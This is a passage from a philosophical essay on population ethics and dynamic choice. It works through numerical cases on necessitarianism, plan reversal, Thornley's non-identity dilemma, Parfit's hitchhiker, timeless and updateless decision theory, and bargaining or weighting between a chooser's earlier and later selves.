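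Now suppose she is a necessitarian and decides about the effort after the birth. Before conception only she counts, so she ranks carelessness first, at 12, then no child, then effort. After the birth the boy exists in every remaining history, so he counts too, and she ranks effort above carelessness, by 27 to 17.

If she is naive, she has the child expecting to raise him carelessly, but then makes the effort and ends up with 7, the result she had ranked last. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this, compares 10 with 7 and stays childless. If she is resolute, she has the child and raises him carelessly, although by then she ranks making the effort 10 units higher.

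The sophisticated necessitarian and the defender both stay childless, but for different reasons. Suppose that before conception the woman could sign a contract committing her to carelessness, at a loss of 1 unit. The sophisticated necessitarian signs it, because 11 is more than 10. The defender refuses, because choosing carelessness while effort is still possible is wrong, even before the boy exists.

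### Necessitarianism applied once and applied repeatedly

A necessitarian can draw up her list of beings once, at the start, or again at every step.

If the woman draws up her list of whose welfare counts once and keeps to it, she has a fixed ranking of histories and never reverses a plan. The list can include beings who do not exist yet. Suppose the last living creature on Earth can wreck the planet or leave it pristine, and an alien who will be born elsewhere in any case will later come to live there. A fixed-date rule adopted now would ignore the alien, but necessitarianism applied once counts it. The woman's son is not on her list, because he never exists under one of the plans open to her at the start. She would still rank the careless plan first if it gave him a welfare of −100 instead of 5.

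If she redraws the list at every step, a person joins it once every history still possible includes them. As with presentism, one plan's later lead over another equals its earlier lead plus the stakes of everyone who has joined the list since.

Before conception, carelessness scores 5 units higher than effort. Once the boy is certain to exist, his welfare counts too. He gets 5 units under carelessness and 20 under effort, a loss of 15, so carelessness now scores 10 units lower than effort. The two ways of applying the rule agree until a choice makes someone's existence certain. After that, they disagree if the option that was ahead would leave that person worse off by more than its original lead.

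### When nobody knows which child it will be

The couple in the savings case were expecting a particular child. Suppose instead that they are certain to have one child, but chance will determine whether they conceive in January or March, and each month would produce a different child. Neither child is certain to exist, so a necessitarian couple count only themselves and plan to spend, since spending totals 100 and saving 90. After a January conception, the January child is certain to exist, so they count that child too and switch to saving, which now totals 160 against 140 for spending.

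They can say that they have learned which child it is, but this information is irrelevant to what they should do with the money. They had planned to spend it, even though they would have chosen to save it if asked to suppose that the January child would be born, and likewise for the March child.

Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, counts people in a way that avoids this. For each way chance might turn out, he asks who would exist under both acts he is comparing. If the couple conceive in January, the January child exists whether they spend or save, and the same goes for March. So one child or the other counts from the start.

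This does not help if the couple choose the month themselves, because then no single child exists under every plan. Another repair is to match people across histories. If the January child and the March child are counterparts, each filling the role of "the couple's child", then that child appears in every history and the couple prefer saving throughout.

Christopher Meacham developed a view of this kind, which pairs off as many people as possible. Thomas thinks Meacham's way of choosing the pairs is inconsistent over time, and suggests averaging over all pairings that match everyone who exists in both histories with themselves. Suppose one history adds two people, with welfare levels of 20 and 60, and another adds a different person with 50. The person with 50 could be paired with either of the other two, so their counterpart has 40 on average. The second history is therefore better for the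 matched person by 10 units on average.

Matching also implies that a couple choosing between two possible children should have the happier one, which many people welcome. But David Boonin points out that it seems unobjectionable to breed a horse with a good but modest life instead of having a human child with a better one. A theory that matches people therefore needs an account of who can be a counterpart of whom, and Thomas allows that the answer may be partly indeterminate.

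### Removing plans that will not last

Stijn Bruers proposes a rule that stops a chooser from adopting a plan it will later abandon. He adds up everyone's welfare, except that of possible people whose lives would be good but below some threshold. In his example, the threshold is 2, and one person can create another and then decide how to divide what they have.

| History | First person | Second person | Value before the second exists | Value afterwards |
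|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second person | 10 | – | 10 | – |
| Generous division | 4.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Selfish division | 9.9 | 1 | 9.9 | 10.9 |

The generous division looks best at first, so the first person creates the second. The second person then exists in every remaining history and counts in full, so the selfish division now ranks above the generous one. The same can happen with a third person, a fourth and so on, and each addition takes 0.1 units from the first person. After 200 rounds, the first person has −10 and the 200 others have 1 each. Bruers had designed his theory to avoid the Very Repugnant Conclusion, the view that very happy people should accept misery so that enough lives barely worth living can exist, but this sequence leads to it.

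His remedy is to remove from the first decision any option that looks best now but will later look worse than another. This excludes the generous division, so having no second person is then the better option, by 10 to 9.9. In the woman's case, the rule excludes carelessness, so she has no child.

This is a form of sophisticated choice and has the same drawbacks. If the first person could give up 0.2 units to make the generous division binding, they would make this sacrifice because the division's value of 10.3 would exceed 10. A chooser with a fixed ranking would not need the commitment. The rule also applies only when there is a later decision. If the first person could press a single button that created the second and divided everything generously, they would press it because nothing could overtake that option afterwards, even though the same history is unacceptable when it takes two steps.

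In Bruers's theory, the people who exist in every available history also choose the threshold, by averaging the levels they prefer. New arrivals can therefore change the ranking through their preferred thresholds as well as their welfare.

### Weighing the reasons between each pair

Minimising harm can also lead to the defender's choice in the three-option case. Compared with each person's best option, the woman loses 2 units if she has no child and 5 if she has the boy and makes the effort, while the boy loses 15 if she is careless, so having no child does the least harm.

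An abstract in Saarland University's *WoW 2024 Schedule and Abstracts* (2024) describes the idea behind such a rule. When someone does worse under one option than under another, we might take this as a reason to prefer only the second option to the first, or as a reason to prefer any available option to the first, even one under which the person does no better. On the latter view, three options that each leave one person 50 units worse off are equally objectionable, and the cycle of obligations disappears.

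But adding up harms over the whole set of options can give strange results. In a case from Jacob Ross that Thomas discusses, Adam can exist alone with 10, Adam and Eve can have 20 each, or Adam can have −200 and Eve 100. Giving them 20 each beats either of the other options in a straight choice. When all three are available, the harms are 10, 80 and 220, because Eve could have had 100. A chooser who minimises harm therefore leaves Adam alone with 10 because of a third option that nobody would take.

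Thomas therefore starts by comparing options in pairs and gives each comparison a strength. He borrows the rest of his rule from a voting method devised by Markus Schulze. Option A beats option B if, for some level of strength, a chain of reasons, each at least that strong, leads from B to A and no such chain leads from A to B. An option is permissible if no other option beats it.

How strong the reasons are depends on how one develops the procreation asymmetry. On the views that Thomas calls "hard", creating happy people cannot make up for a loss to people who exist either way. The woman's reasons then have these strengths:

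| Comparison | Strength |
|---|---|
| Carelessness over no child | 2 |
| Effort over carelessness | 10 |
| No child over effort | 3 |

A chain leads from carelessness through effort to no child, and its weakest link has a strength of 3. The only chain back has a strength of 2, so no child beats carelessness by 3 to 2. No child also beats effort by 3 to 2, so she should stay childless. The rule also forbids her from paying a pointless fee of 0.5 units while staying childless, which a rule that followed the chains without weighing them would permit.

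The result depends on the figures. If carelessness gave her 14 instead of 12, the weakest link would be the one from effort to no child. She would then be required to have the boy and make the effort, and would end up 3 units worse off than if she had stayed childless, as Wilma did in the Parent Trap. On Thomas's "soft" views, where additional happy lives can offset a loss to others, this happens even with the original figures. *Repugnance and replacement* reports a similar effect on a larger scale. Many views, including some person-affecting ones, endorse the Repugnant Conclusion in a choice among three options, one of which benefits existing people while adding lives barely worth living.

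Thomas sets sequences of choices aside, and his rule can lead to reversals in them. If effort would give the boy only 11 and the other original figures stay the same, effort beats carelessness by 18 to 17. On the hard view, carelessness is then the only permissible plan at the outset, because the reason for preferring effort to it is the weakest link. After the birth, only effort and carelessness remain, and effort leads by 1. If she applies the rule again, she makes the effort and ends up with 7. The soft views always permit an act that maximises expected total welfare, so their adherents can avoid reversals by always choosing such an act, but they will then behave exactly as if they held the total view.

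### A child with a small chance of a bad life

Thomas's theory also covers risk. Suppose Eve's welfare will depend on a coin toss. It will be 100 if the coin lands on heads or tails, and −1 if it lands on its edge, which has a chance of one in a thousand. A rule of minimising expected harm forbids creating her, because not creating her harms nobody and creating her has an expected harm of 0.001. Since any child might turn out to have a bad life, this rule would generally forbid having children, unless other people gained enough.

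On all of Thomas's views, good prospects can offset bad ones without making it obligatory to create someone. Eve's expected gain of 99.9 units more than offsets the expected harm, so creating her is permissible, but the surplus doesn't make it obligatory.

He also proves that, under three principles, what a theory permits when outcomes are certain determines what it permits when they are risky. Suppose a choice would create three people, two with 10 and one with −1. The first principle is that it makes no difference which of the three has the bad life, so a fair lottery could decide. The second is that only each person's own prospects matter, and under the lottery each has a one-in-three chance of −1. The third is that the number of people with the same prospects makes no difference. Creating the three is therefore permissible if and only if creating one person with those prospects is. Anyone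 who accepts these principles and would let a couple have a child with a small chance of a bad life must also allow the creation of some bad lives in a group whose lives are good on average.

### Thornley's dilemma

In *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley argues against every view on which, other things equal, we may create a happy person but don't have to. He divides these views into narrow and wide. In a choice between creating Amy with a welfare of 1 and creating Bobby with a welfare of 100, narrow views permit creating Amy, while wide views, including those that match counterparts, require creating Bobby.

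Against narrow views, Thornley adds the option of creating both children with 10 each. There are then three things a narrow view could imply:

- *Creating Amy alone is still permissible.* We may then reject an option that is better for Amy, adds only a person with a good life, and is perfectly equal. One could object that creating both children harms Bobby, who could have had 100. Thornley answers that this is a reason to create Bobby alone, and no reason to create Amy alone, since Bobby would then not exist at all.
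- *Creating both is permissible.* We may then reduce Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 to add a mediocre life. Even the total view forbids this, because 20 is less than 100.
- *Only creating Bobby alone is permissible.* As on Spencer's view, an option that is itself wrong then removes the permission to create Amy alone.

Thornley compares the last of these to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who chose apple pie over blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he learned there was also cherry. A defender can explain the switch by saying that Amy, at 1, now has a complaint because she could have had 10. But creating Bobby instead doesn't help Amy, who misses out on a good life as a result.

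The same reasoning can count against having twins. Suppose the parents can either have both twins, giving Amy 99 and Bobby 100 or the reverse, or have neither. Whichever twin gets 99 could have had 100. If that is a reason against having the twins, and their good lives are no reason in favour, the parents should have neither.

This objection also applies to the case of the woman with three options. Being careless was permissible until making an effort became possible, and the defender would not have her make that effort. The defender rules out carelessness because it would wrong the boy, so he never gets a life that would have been good for him.

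Thornley argues against all wide views using the case of the two levers, one of which creates Amy while the other prevents Bobby. All wide views imply that pulling both levers is wrong when someone has tied them together. If tying them makes no moral difference, it is also wrong to pull both separately, so someone who has created Amy must not prevent Bobby. If past choices make no moral difference either, it is wrong to prevent Bobby even if one never created Amy. But then we must create Bobby, which contradicts the claim that creating happy people is optional.

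Thornley credits Olle Risberg with the reply that tying the levers matters because it removes the options of creating both children or neither. Thornley then imagines a single choice among four buttons, one for each of the four results. Risberg's reply implies that pressing the button for Amy alone would be permissible, which fits poorly with the view that we should create the happier child.

Defenders of resolute choice will prefer to say that past choices matter. Thornley does not reject resolute choice in general, but asks for whose sake someone would have to create Bobby after creating Amy. It cannot be for Amy's sake, because nothing can now change how her life goes. If it is for Bobby's sake, the same reason applied before Amy existed. If it is for nobody's sake, the view is no longer consistent with the idea that moral reasons come from effects on people.

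### Outcomes that nobody chooses

Any appeal to the available options assumes that someone has those options. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen objects that outcomes can also come about without anyone choosing them. If an additional happy person existing by chance would make the outcome better, he finds it hard to see why the same should not be true when somebody causes that person to exist.

He uses a case like the following to show how much depends on this. One figure here is slightly higher than his, so that the totals differ.

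| History | First person | Second person | Third person | Fourth person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 7 | – |

B and C seem equally good, since they contain the same number of people at the same levels. Anyone who adds up the welfare of a fixed group will rank D above C, by 10 to 9, and therefore above B. If B were better than A, D would also be better than A. But D differs from A only in having one more happy person, which is supposed to be neutral. Someone who accepts neutrality must therefore deny that B is better than A, even though B replaces a life not worth living with two lives worth living. A chooser might reply that the comparisons depend on which options are available, but that reply doesn't work if the four histories are only ways things might turn out.

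Thomas agrees that "better than" is transitive, but offers a theory of what we ought to choose, in which cycles can occur. Mogensen suggests that Thomas may not be ranking outcomes. He finds views about obligation much more plausible than the claim that additional happy lives do not improve an outcome.

With this reply, the defender keeps the theory of action but concedes a good deal about value. Thomas himself calls total welfare a leading candidate for what makes outcomes good. On that combination of views, the woman may stay childless even though the history in which she makes the effort is better, and she would have reason to be pleased if that history came about by accident. The defender then has to explain why she has no duty to bring about the better outcome, even when doing so would require no sacrifice from anyone.

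### Keeping a plan after the ranking has changed

A resolute woman who has the boy and raises him carelessly gets the 12 units that looked best at the start. Whether this is rational depends on why anyone should keep to a plan.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dynamic choice describes Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness, and the money arrives before the time to drink. Someone who knows they will have no reason to drink can hardly form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that it is rational to adopt the plan and then drink, because people who deliberate this way serve their own concerns better. Others find this so implausible that they count it against the theory.

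Even if Gauthier and McClennen are right about the toxin, their argument does not carry over easily to the woman. The person who drinks the toxin wants the same things at midnight as in the afternoon, and is glad at both times to be someone who keeps to plans. The woman's ranking changes with the birth, so that carelessness best serves her earlier concerns and effort her later ones. Telling her to deliberate in whatever way best serves her concerns does not settle whether she should go by the earlier or the later ones.

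Bratman's account of planning supports abandoning the plan. On his view, a rational planner considers how she will see things when the plan is complete, and normally avoids changes that she will regret. Someone saving for retirement should therefore resist a small treat, because the temptation will pass and they will be glad they held out. But the woman's change of ranking lasts. At the end of a careless upbringing the boy will still count, and she will wish she had made the effort. In later work Bratman suggests that there may instead be rational pressure to bring one's preferences back into line with the plan. For her, this would mean no longer giving weight to her son's welfare.

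Resoluteness is easier to defend when neither option is better than the other, as with the couple who turned down anything worse than what they had given up. The encyclopedia entry takes an example from Broome, in which Abraham must either obey God's command to sacrifice his son Isaac or save him. If he sets out to obey and then turns back at the foot of the mountain, he has damaged his son's trust for nothing, which he could have avoided by keeping to either plan.

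The woman can offer her son one defence of carelessness. If she had been someone who would abandon the plan, she would have foreseen the effort and stayed childless, and he would never have had his good life. This defence appeals to the policy that led to his existence, as updateless choice does, and it has no force if a careless upbringing would make his life not worth living.

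## Agreements between earlier and later selves

A resolute chooser keeps to a plan because it has adopted the plan, even if it now ranks another option higher. Under timeless decision theory, by contrast, keeping to the plan can be best by the chooser's current ranking. This could help a creator whose ranking will change, since acting on the earlier ranking and then on the later one sometimes leads to a result that is poor by both.

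### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a traveller whose car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He promises the only other driver a large reward for taking him home, where he keeps his money. But he cannot lie convincingly, and he never does anything he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would only cost him money, so he knows he would not pay. The driver can tell that he would not pay and leaves him in the desert for the night.

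Parfit argues that the traveller cannot simply decide to pay, because nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. He thinks it would be rational for the traveller to make himself trustworthy, if he could, but still irrational to hand over the money afterwards. He defends this with the example of a man who takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that a robber can no longer control him by threatening the man's children. It is rational for the man to take the drug, even though it makes him act irrationally.

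Paying is also rational under timeless decision theory. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) treats a decision as the output of a computation that can occur in more than one place. The driver's guess about the traveller depends on that computation's output. If the output is "pay", the traveller gets home but is poorer, and if it is "don't pay", he stays in the desert. He prefers the first result, so he pays, and he doesn't need to have bound himself beforehand. Yudkowsky had already claimed that the theory gives this answer in an earlier post, *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, where the reward is $100 and the driver is an expert at reading faces.

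Under causal decision theory, which evaluates an act only by its effects, the traveller should not pay once he is home, because nothing he does there can put him back in the desert.

The timeless theory does not treat every correlation in this way. Yudkowsky describes a trial in which volunteers drink one of two sodas. One soda gives them an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and earns them a million dollars, while the other makes them want vanilla and earns them nothing. Anyone who then eats vanilla gets an extra $1,000. Choosing chocolate is good evidence of having drunk the million-dollar soda, but the organisers assigned the sodas at random, without predicting anyone's choice. A volunteer should therefore eat vanilla.

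### A path that both selves prefer

The presentist trustee for Alice and Bob again chooses between *u* and *v* before Bob's birth and between *x* and *y* after it. The trustee's first self, who chooses before the birth, counts only Alice's welfare, while the second self, who chooses after it, adds up Alice's and Bob's.

In this version, *u* gives Alice 1 and Bob −1, while *v* gives Alice nothing and Bob 2. Option *x* gives Alice 2 and Bob −2, while *y* gives Alice nothing and Bob 1.

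| Path | Alice | Bob | Value to the first self | Value to the second self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u*, then *x* | 3 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| *u*, then *y* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *v*, then *x* | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| *v*, then *y* | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

After the birth, *y* adds 1 to the total and *x* adds nothing, so the second self chooses *y* whatever the first self did. The first self foresees this and chooses *u*, which is 1 unit better for Alice. The two selves end up with *u* and then *y*, worth 1 to each, although *v* and then *x* would have been worth 2 to each.

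The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what is best for themselves given what the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the original example of Alice and Bob, the two selves could not both gain by cooperating, because every path that one self preferred to *u*-then-*y* was worse for the other.

John Nash proposed a standard way to choose among possible agreements in 1950. As Dagan, Volij and Winter (2001), in *The Time-Preference Nash Solution*, explain, he described a bargaining problem by the pairs of utilities available to the two parties and left out most other details. Each party also has a fallback, which is what it gets if they fail to agree. Among the agreements that leave neither party below its fallback, the Nash solution maximises the product of their gains. With *u*-then-*y* as the fallback, the product is

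(first self's value − 1) × (second self's value − 1).

The product of the two selves' gains over their fallbacks is 1 × 1 = 1 for *v*-then-*x*. The paths *u*-then-*x* and *v*-then-*y* each leave one self below its fallback, so neither is an acceptable agreement. The answer is the same if the selves can agree on a lottery between paths. Shifting some probability to *u*-then-*x* gives the first self 1 unit for every 2 the second loses, and shifting it to *v*-then-*y* gives the second self 1 unit for every 2 the first loses. Since both selves start with gains of 1, either shift lowers the product.

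### Why the second self would keep its side

Once the first self has chosen *v*, breaking the agreement looks attractive because the second self could reach a total of 3 by choosing *y*, but only 2 by keeping the agreement.

A second self that follows timeless decision theory asks how its procedure should respond to *v*, knowing that the first self predicted the response. If the response were *y*, the first self would have chosen *u*, and the total would be 1. If the response is *x*, the first self chooses *v*, and the total is 2. The second self counts Bob in full, so it ranks 2 above 1 and chooses *x*.

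The reasoning depends on the prediction. If the first self had picked *v* by tossing a coin, the second self's answer would not have influenced that choice, and the second self should choose *y*.

Prediction need not be perfect, however. Suppose the first self predicts correctly with probability *p*, and chooses *v* whenever it predicts that the second self will keep the agreement. The second self can then expect

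keeping: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*
breaking: 1*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*.

Keeping is better if *p* is above two thirds. The first self should choose *v* only if it thinks the chance of cooperation is better than even, because *v* is worth 2 to it if the second self cooperates and nothing if it doesn't, while *u* is worth 1. Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* similarly points out that the desert problem can be important even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces.

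A program that can examine its own code might easily meet these conditions. Expectant parents may find it harder, since they have to predict what they will do once they love a child they have not yet met.

The second self also has to make its cooperation conditional, choosing *x* after *v* and *y* after *u*. If it were going to choose *x* regardless, the first self would choose *u* and get 3, leaving the second with nothing. Edward McClennen, whom Yudkowsky discusses, described a related game between two players called Row and Column. Row moves first and would cooperate if Column were going to, so McClennen held Column responsible for the bad result. Here, though, the first self would exploit unconditional cooperation, so both selves contribute to the problem.

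In the simplest prisoner's dilemma, the two sides can rely on symmetry. If they run the same procedure on the same problem, they will do the same thing, and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The trustee's two selves have different aims and move at different times, so their positions are not symmetric. They can still run the same procedure if it takes a ranking as an input and carries out any agreement that both rankings favour over acting separately. This would fail if becoming a parent changed how someone makes decisions as well as whom they care about.

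Yudkowsky admits in his post that the theory works only when the other side's choice depends in a simple way on one's own. The theory has no general answer when each side wants to cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on its own. The trustee avoids this regress because the second self sees what the first has done before replying.

Timeless reasoning also solves the savings couple's problem with the annuity, since both their rankings place staying free and then spending above signing, by 3 units. Once the parents have stayed free, saving ranks 20 units above spending, but timeless parents still spend, because parents who were going to save would have signed the annuity. The parents get the 3 units, and the child gains nothing.

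The later couple might still bargain for something more. If the two selves could agree on a lottery, under the Nash solution they would save with probability 7.5 per cent and otherwise spend. On average, this would give the child 2.25 units more than signing the annuity.

Parfit could accept that a trustee does better by being disposed to cooperate and still call the choice of *x* irrational. Once *v* is in the past, *x* lowers the total, and the benefits of a disposition do not automatically justify each act that comes from it. Yudkowsky suggests judging a procedure by the outcomes its users get. By that standard, choosing *x* is part of the procedure that gives the second self 2 instead of 1. People who think that only an act's remaining effects can count in its favour will reject this standard.

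Many people keep promises without doing any of this arithmetic. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* suggests an evolutionary reason. Situations like the hitchhiker's give an advantage to minds that can follow through on an act when being disposed to do it was beneficial, and to such minds the act may feel like something they should do. If this is right, parents might keep an agreement with their earlier selves because they feel obliged to, though the explanation doesn't settle whether they are obliged.

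### When the first self can bind its successor

The first self does not need an agreement if it can control the second choice. By adopting the fixed-date rule before Bob's birth, it gets *u* and then *x*, which is worth 3 to it and −3 to Bob. Cooperating would give the first self 2.

Yudkowsky distinguishes two reasons for committing oneself in advance. Ulysses has himself tied up because he expects his preferences to change. The traveller in the desert wants to commit himself in order to influence the driver, and his own preferences stay the same. A commitment like the traveller's makes cooperation possible, but one like Ulysses's means the earlier trustee needs no partner.

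If adopting the fixed-date rule takes *c* units of welfare from Alice, the first self gets 3 − *c* by binding. The bargain of *v* and then *x* gives it 2, so the bargain survives only when *c* is above 1. If *c* is 0.5, the first self can expect 2.5 without an agreement and will reject the bargain. The two selves could still avoid the welfare loss from binding by agreeing on a lottery between *u*-then-*x* and *v*-then-*x*. In the Nash solution, *v*-then-*x* has a probability of only one in eight. Being able to bind its successor therefore gives the first self most of what it wants, even if it never does so.

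The agreement works between earlier and later selves that can predict each other well but cannot control each other. This is a serious limitation for a chooser that can rewrite its own aims, because if it understands its own workings well enough to predict its later choices, it may often be able to change them too.

### Who is party to the agreement?

Bob gets nothing under either *u*-then-*y* or *v*-then-*x*, so Alice receives the whole gain from cooperation. The second self counts Bob's welfare equally with Alice's, but it agrees to take 2 units from him in the second choice in return for the 2 he received in the first. The total view, which counts him from the beginning, would have given him 3.

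He has some reason to be glad that his trustee cooperates, because a first self that could rely on cooperation might not go to the trouble of binding the later one. But the agreement is between one chooser's earlier and later selves, and he is not a party to it. It can be good by both selves' rankings and still be bad for someone whose interests those rankings take into account.

Wilma's choice in the Parent Trap shows how bad such an agreement can be. If she is a presentist, having Pebbles without the cure beats staying childless by 12 to 10 before Pebbles exists and by 11 to 10 afterwards, even though Pebbles would have a welfare of −1. With childlessness as the fallback, the Nash product for having Pebbles without the cure is 2 × 1 = 2. The earlier Wilma would reject the cure, because it leaves her with 2 instead of the 10 she gets by staying childless. Her two selves would therefore agree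 to create a child whose life is not worth living.

A further difficulty is that Wilma's later self will exist only if she has Pebbles. If every possible later self takes part in the bargaining, there will be one for each child she might have, including those she never has. If only the later selves that will actually exist take part, the agreement determines who was entitled to negotiate it, much as a choice under actualism determines the standard by which it is judged. If no later self takes part, the present self has nobody to bargain with.

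Adding more selves makes it less clear which agreement they should reach. Yudkowsky's post includes a puzzle from Robin Hanson in which ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six can then join the four who were left out, taking a quarter each and giving those four an eighth each, so all six in the new group gain. Another majority can always overturn the new division in the same way. A creator's successive selves cannot regroup so freely, because they act in a fixed order. But a creator who expects many births will have many rankings, and Yudkowsky did not have a general theory for bargaining among several parties.

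Nash's method gives each self equal standing. Multiplying all of one self's values by ten leaves the solution unchanged, which is convenient when the selves measure value on different scales. But it also means that a self concerned with ten billion newcomers has no more formal weight than a self concerned only with Alice.

### Averaging over selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replaces the bargain with a weighted average. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group made up of their past, present and future selves, whose values may differ. The present self chooses on behalf of the group. If *U*_i(*h*) is the value that self *i* gives to history *h*, and α_i is that self's weight, the group's value for the history is

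*U*(*h*) = Σ α_i *U*_i(*h*), with the weights adding up to 1.

The chooser then averages over the histories an act might lead to, using present beliefs about how likely they are. Pettigrew does not average the selves' beliefs as he does their values. All the selves want accurate beliefs, so none can complain if the present self relies on its own best estimate, though they could complain if it relied only on its own values.

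In the trustee's case, suppose the first and second selves get equal weight. The four paths then have these values:

| Path | First self | Second self | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *u*, then *x* | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| *u*, then *y* | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *v*, then *x* | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *v*, then *y* | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

The trustee uses the same average on both occasions, so it chooses *v* and later *x* without any prediction or agreement. It makes the same choices whenever the first self's weight is between one third and two thirds. If the first self has weight α, the average is Alice's welfare plus (1 − α) times Bob's, so Bob counts for less than Alice both before and after his birth. With equal weights, he counts half as much.

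The reversals can return if each self favours itself. Suppose the self that is choosing gives itself a weight of 0.7 and the other self 0.3. After *v*, the second self values *x* at 2 and *y* at 2.1. After *u*, it values *x* at 0.9 and *y* at 1, so it chooses *y* in either case. The first self foresees this, values *u*-then-*y* at 1 and *v*-then-*y* at 0.9, and chooses *u*, which returns them to the outcome they started with.

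Pettigrew allows some favouritism of this kind. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short essay that shares its title with his book, he says that the present self must give some weight to future selves because its decisions affect them, but may be permitted to give itself a bit more. He suggests that it may also owe something to past selves that made sacrifices for it. The first trustee makes such a sacrifice when it chooses *v* instead of *u*. A second self that gave the first a weight of more than one third in return would choose *x* out of gratitude, whereas a timeless second self would choose *x* because of the prediction. Pettigrew does not specify exact weights, and he argues in the book that being open to exploitation does not make a chooser irrational.

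His rule also covers selves that might never exist, because it evaluates each history by the selves that belong to it. In one of his examples, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at about the age of forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child without that risk. She expects to love whichever child she has and to prefer having had that child. Suppose she now values having the first child at 20 and the second at 60, while her later self would value having either one at 80. With equal weights, having the first child scores 50 and waiting scores 70, so she should wait. Her later gladness does not favour either choice, because she would be glad in both cases.

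However, the rule is no longer neutral when applied to a presentist. Suppose a couple could create a child with a welfare of 50 without affecting anyone else. Their present self is indifferent, while the later self that would exist with the child values the history at 50. The average is 25, compared with zero for having no child. The couple therefore have a reason to create the child, though only half as strong as on the total view.

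This calculation requires the different selves to share a common scale, including a common zero. Adding 100 to every value held by the parent self would not change that self's own ranking, but it would make even a child with a welfare of −50 look worth creating. The trustee can use welfare as the common unit, but people whose tastes or ideals have changed may not have one. Pettigrew spends a chapter on whether the values of different selves can be compared.

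Pettigrew also worries that the answer may depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. In his example, someone is deciding whether to adopt a girl called Sophie, who might be an introvert or an extrovert. If adoption is described simply as becoming her parent, it scores 2 and not adopting scores 1. When Pettigrew separates the two possibilities and tracks how the parent's beliefs and values might develop, adoption scores 0. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. The example is weaker than it looks because the second calculation includes a one-in-three chance that the parent becomes certain of the wrong answer about Sophie. If the probabilities match the parent's later beliefs, adoption also scores 2 in the detailed calculation.

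### Aims tied to one's place in time

Presentism tells the trustee to serve whoever exists now, and so refers to its own place in time. Selfishness has a similar feature, because each person's aim refers to "me". In Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), he asks whether such aims can survive when a chooser examines its own decision theory. He describes three ways to design a selfish agent:

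- It values its own perceptions.
- It values states of the world, using a fixed and detailed description of itself that its designers put in at the start.
- It begins by caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

Wei Dai argues that only the second design is reflectively consistent. He tests the designs with a problem in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. In the version in Yudkowsky's post, the predictor asks for $1,000 if the coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, the predictor pays $1,000,000, but only to someone who would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a selfish agent would want to be someone who pays. After heads, agents of the first and third designs refuse, because paying would benefit them only in the tails history, which they have stopped caring about.

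He gives a simpler example in the discussion under the post. Someone is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 for the other. Beforehand, the person wants that copy to choose the 2 units. If the copy cares only about its own perceptions, though, it will take the 1. Timeless reasoning alone gives it no reason to do otherwise, because the other copy has no choice to make in return. An updateless chooser follows the policy that looked best before it received its present evidence, so it would give the other copy the 2 units.

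An agent of the third kind could freeze its current values, which would make it an agent of the second kind. But people judge themselves by something other than their current decision theory, and Wei Dai suggests that a person might see each narrowing of concern as a mistake and want to undo it. Someone who undid every narrowing, back to before their first observation, would no longer be selfish at all. Alternatively, a person might keep their inconsistent way of deciding because they value having a decision theory that doesn't feel too alien. Wei Dai does not choose among these options.

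For a presentist, freezing leads to the fixed-date rule. Going back is less straightforward, because a presentist's list grows as beings are born, whereas the selfish agent's concern shrinks. One way is for the trustee to choose its policy before it learns the date. Suppose it knows the whole story of Alice and Bob and thinks it equally likely that Bob has or has not been born. It then assigns probability one half to its current aim being Alice's welfare and one half to its being their combined welfare. This gives the four paths the values in the table of averages, so the trustee adopts *v* and then *x*. But if it starts certain that Bob has not yet been born, it adopts *u* and then *x*. Updateless reasoning makes the trustee's ranking stable, but the ranking depends on what the trustee knew when it began.

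One commenter objected that selfishness need not be unstable, because an agent can identify the individual it cares about by pointing to itself, without a detailed description. He compared this to a file location stored in a computer's memory, which still refers to the same data after someone moves the whole computer. This is a good answer for a selfish person who is never copied, since "me" keeps referring to the same individual. It does not help a presentist, because "everyone who exists now" refers to Alice before the birth and to both Alice and Bob after it.

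## Choosers whose own existence depends on the policy

Others choose for Bob, Pebbles and the couple's child, but created beings may also make choices themselves, using the same decision procedure as their creator or as each other. The procedure's output then determines the same decision in several places, and may also determine whether some of the choosers exist.

### Updateless choice

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) described the first version of what people later called updateless choice. Dai asks what an AI's decision algorithm, S, should return when it receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm models the world as a program that runs S, perhaps in several places. If S returns Y on input X, then the result is Y everywhere the world runs S, or another program that always gives the same output as S, on X.

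The algorithm doesn't know which program the world is, so it considers a list of candidates. It gives each possible output Y the value

value of Y = Σ P_Y(E) × U(E).

Here E specifies one history for each candidate program, P_Y(E) is the probability of E if S returns Y on input X, and U(E) is how much the chooser values E. The algorithm returns the output with the highest value.

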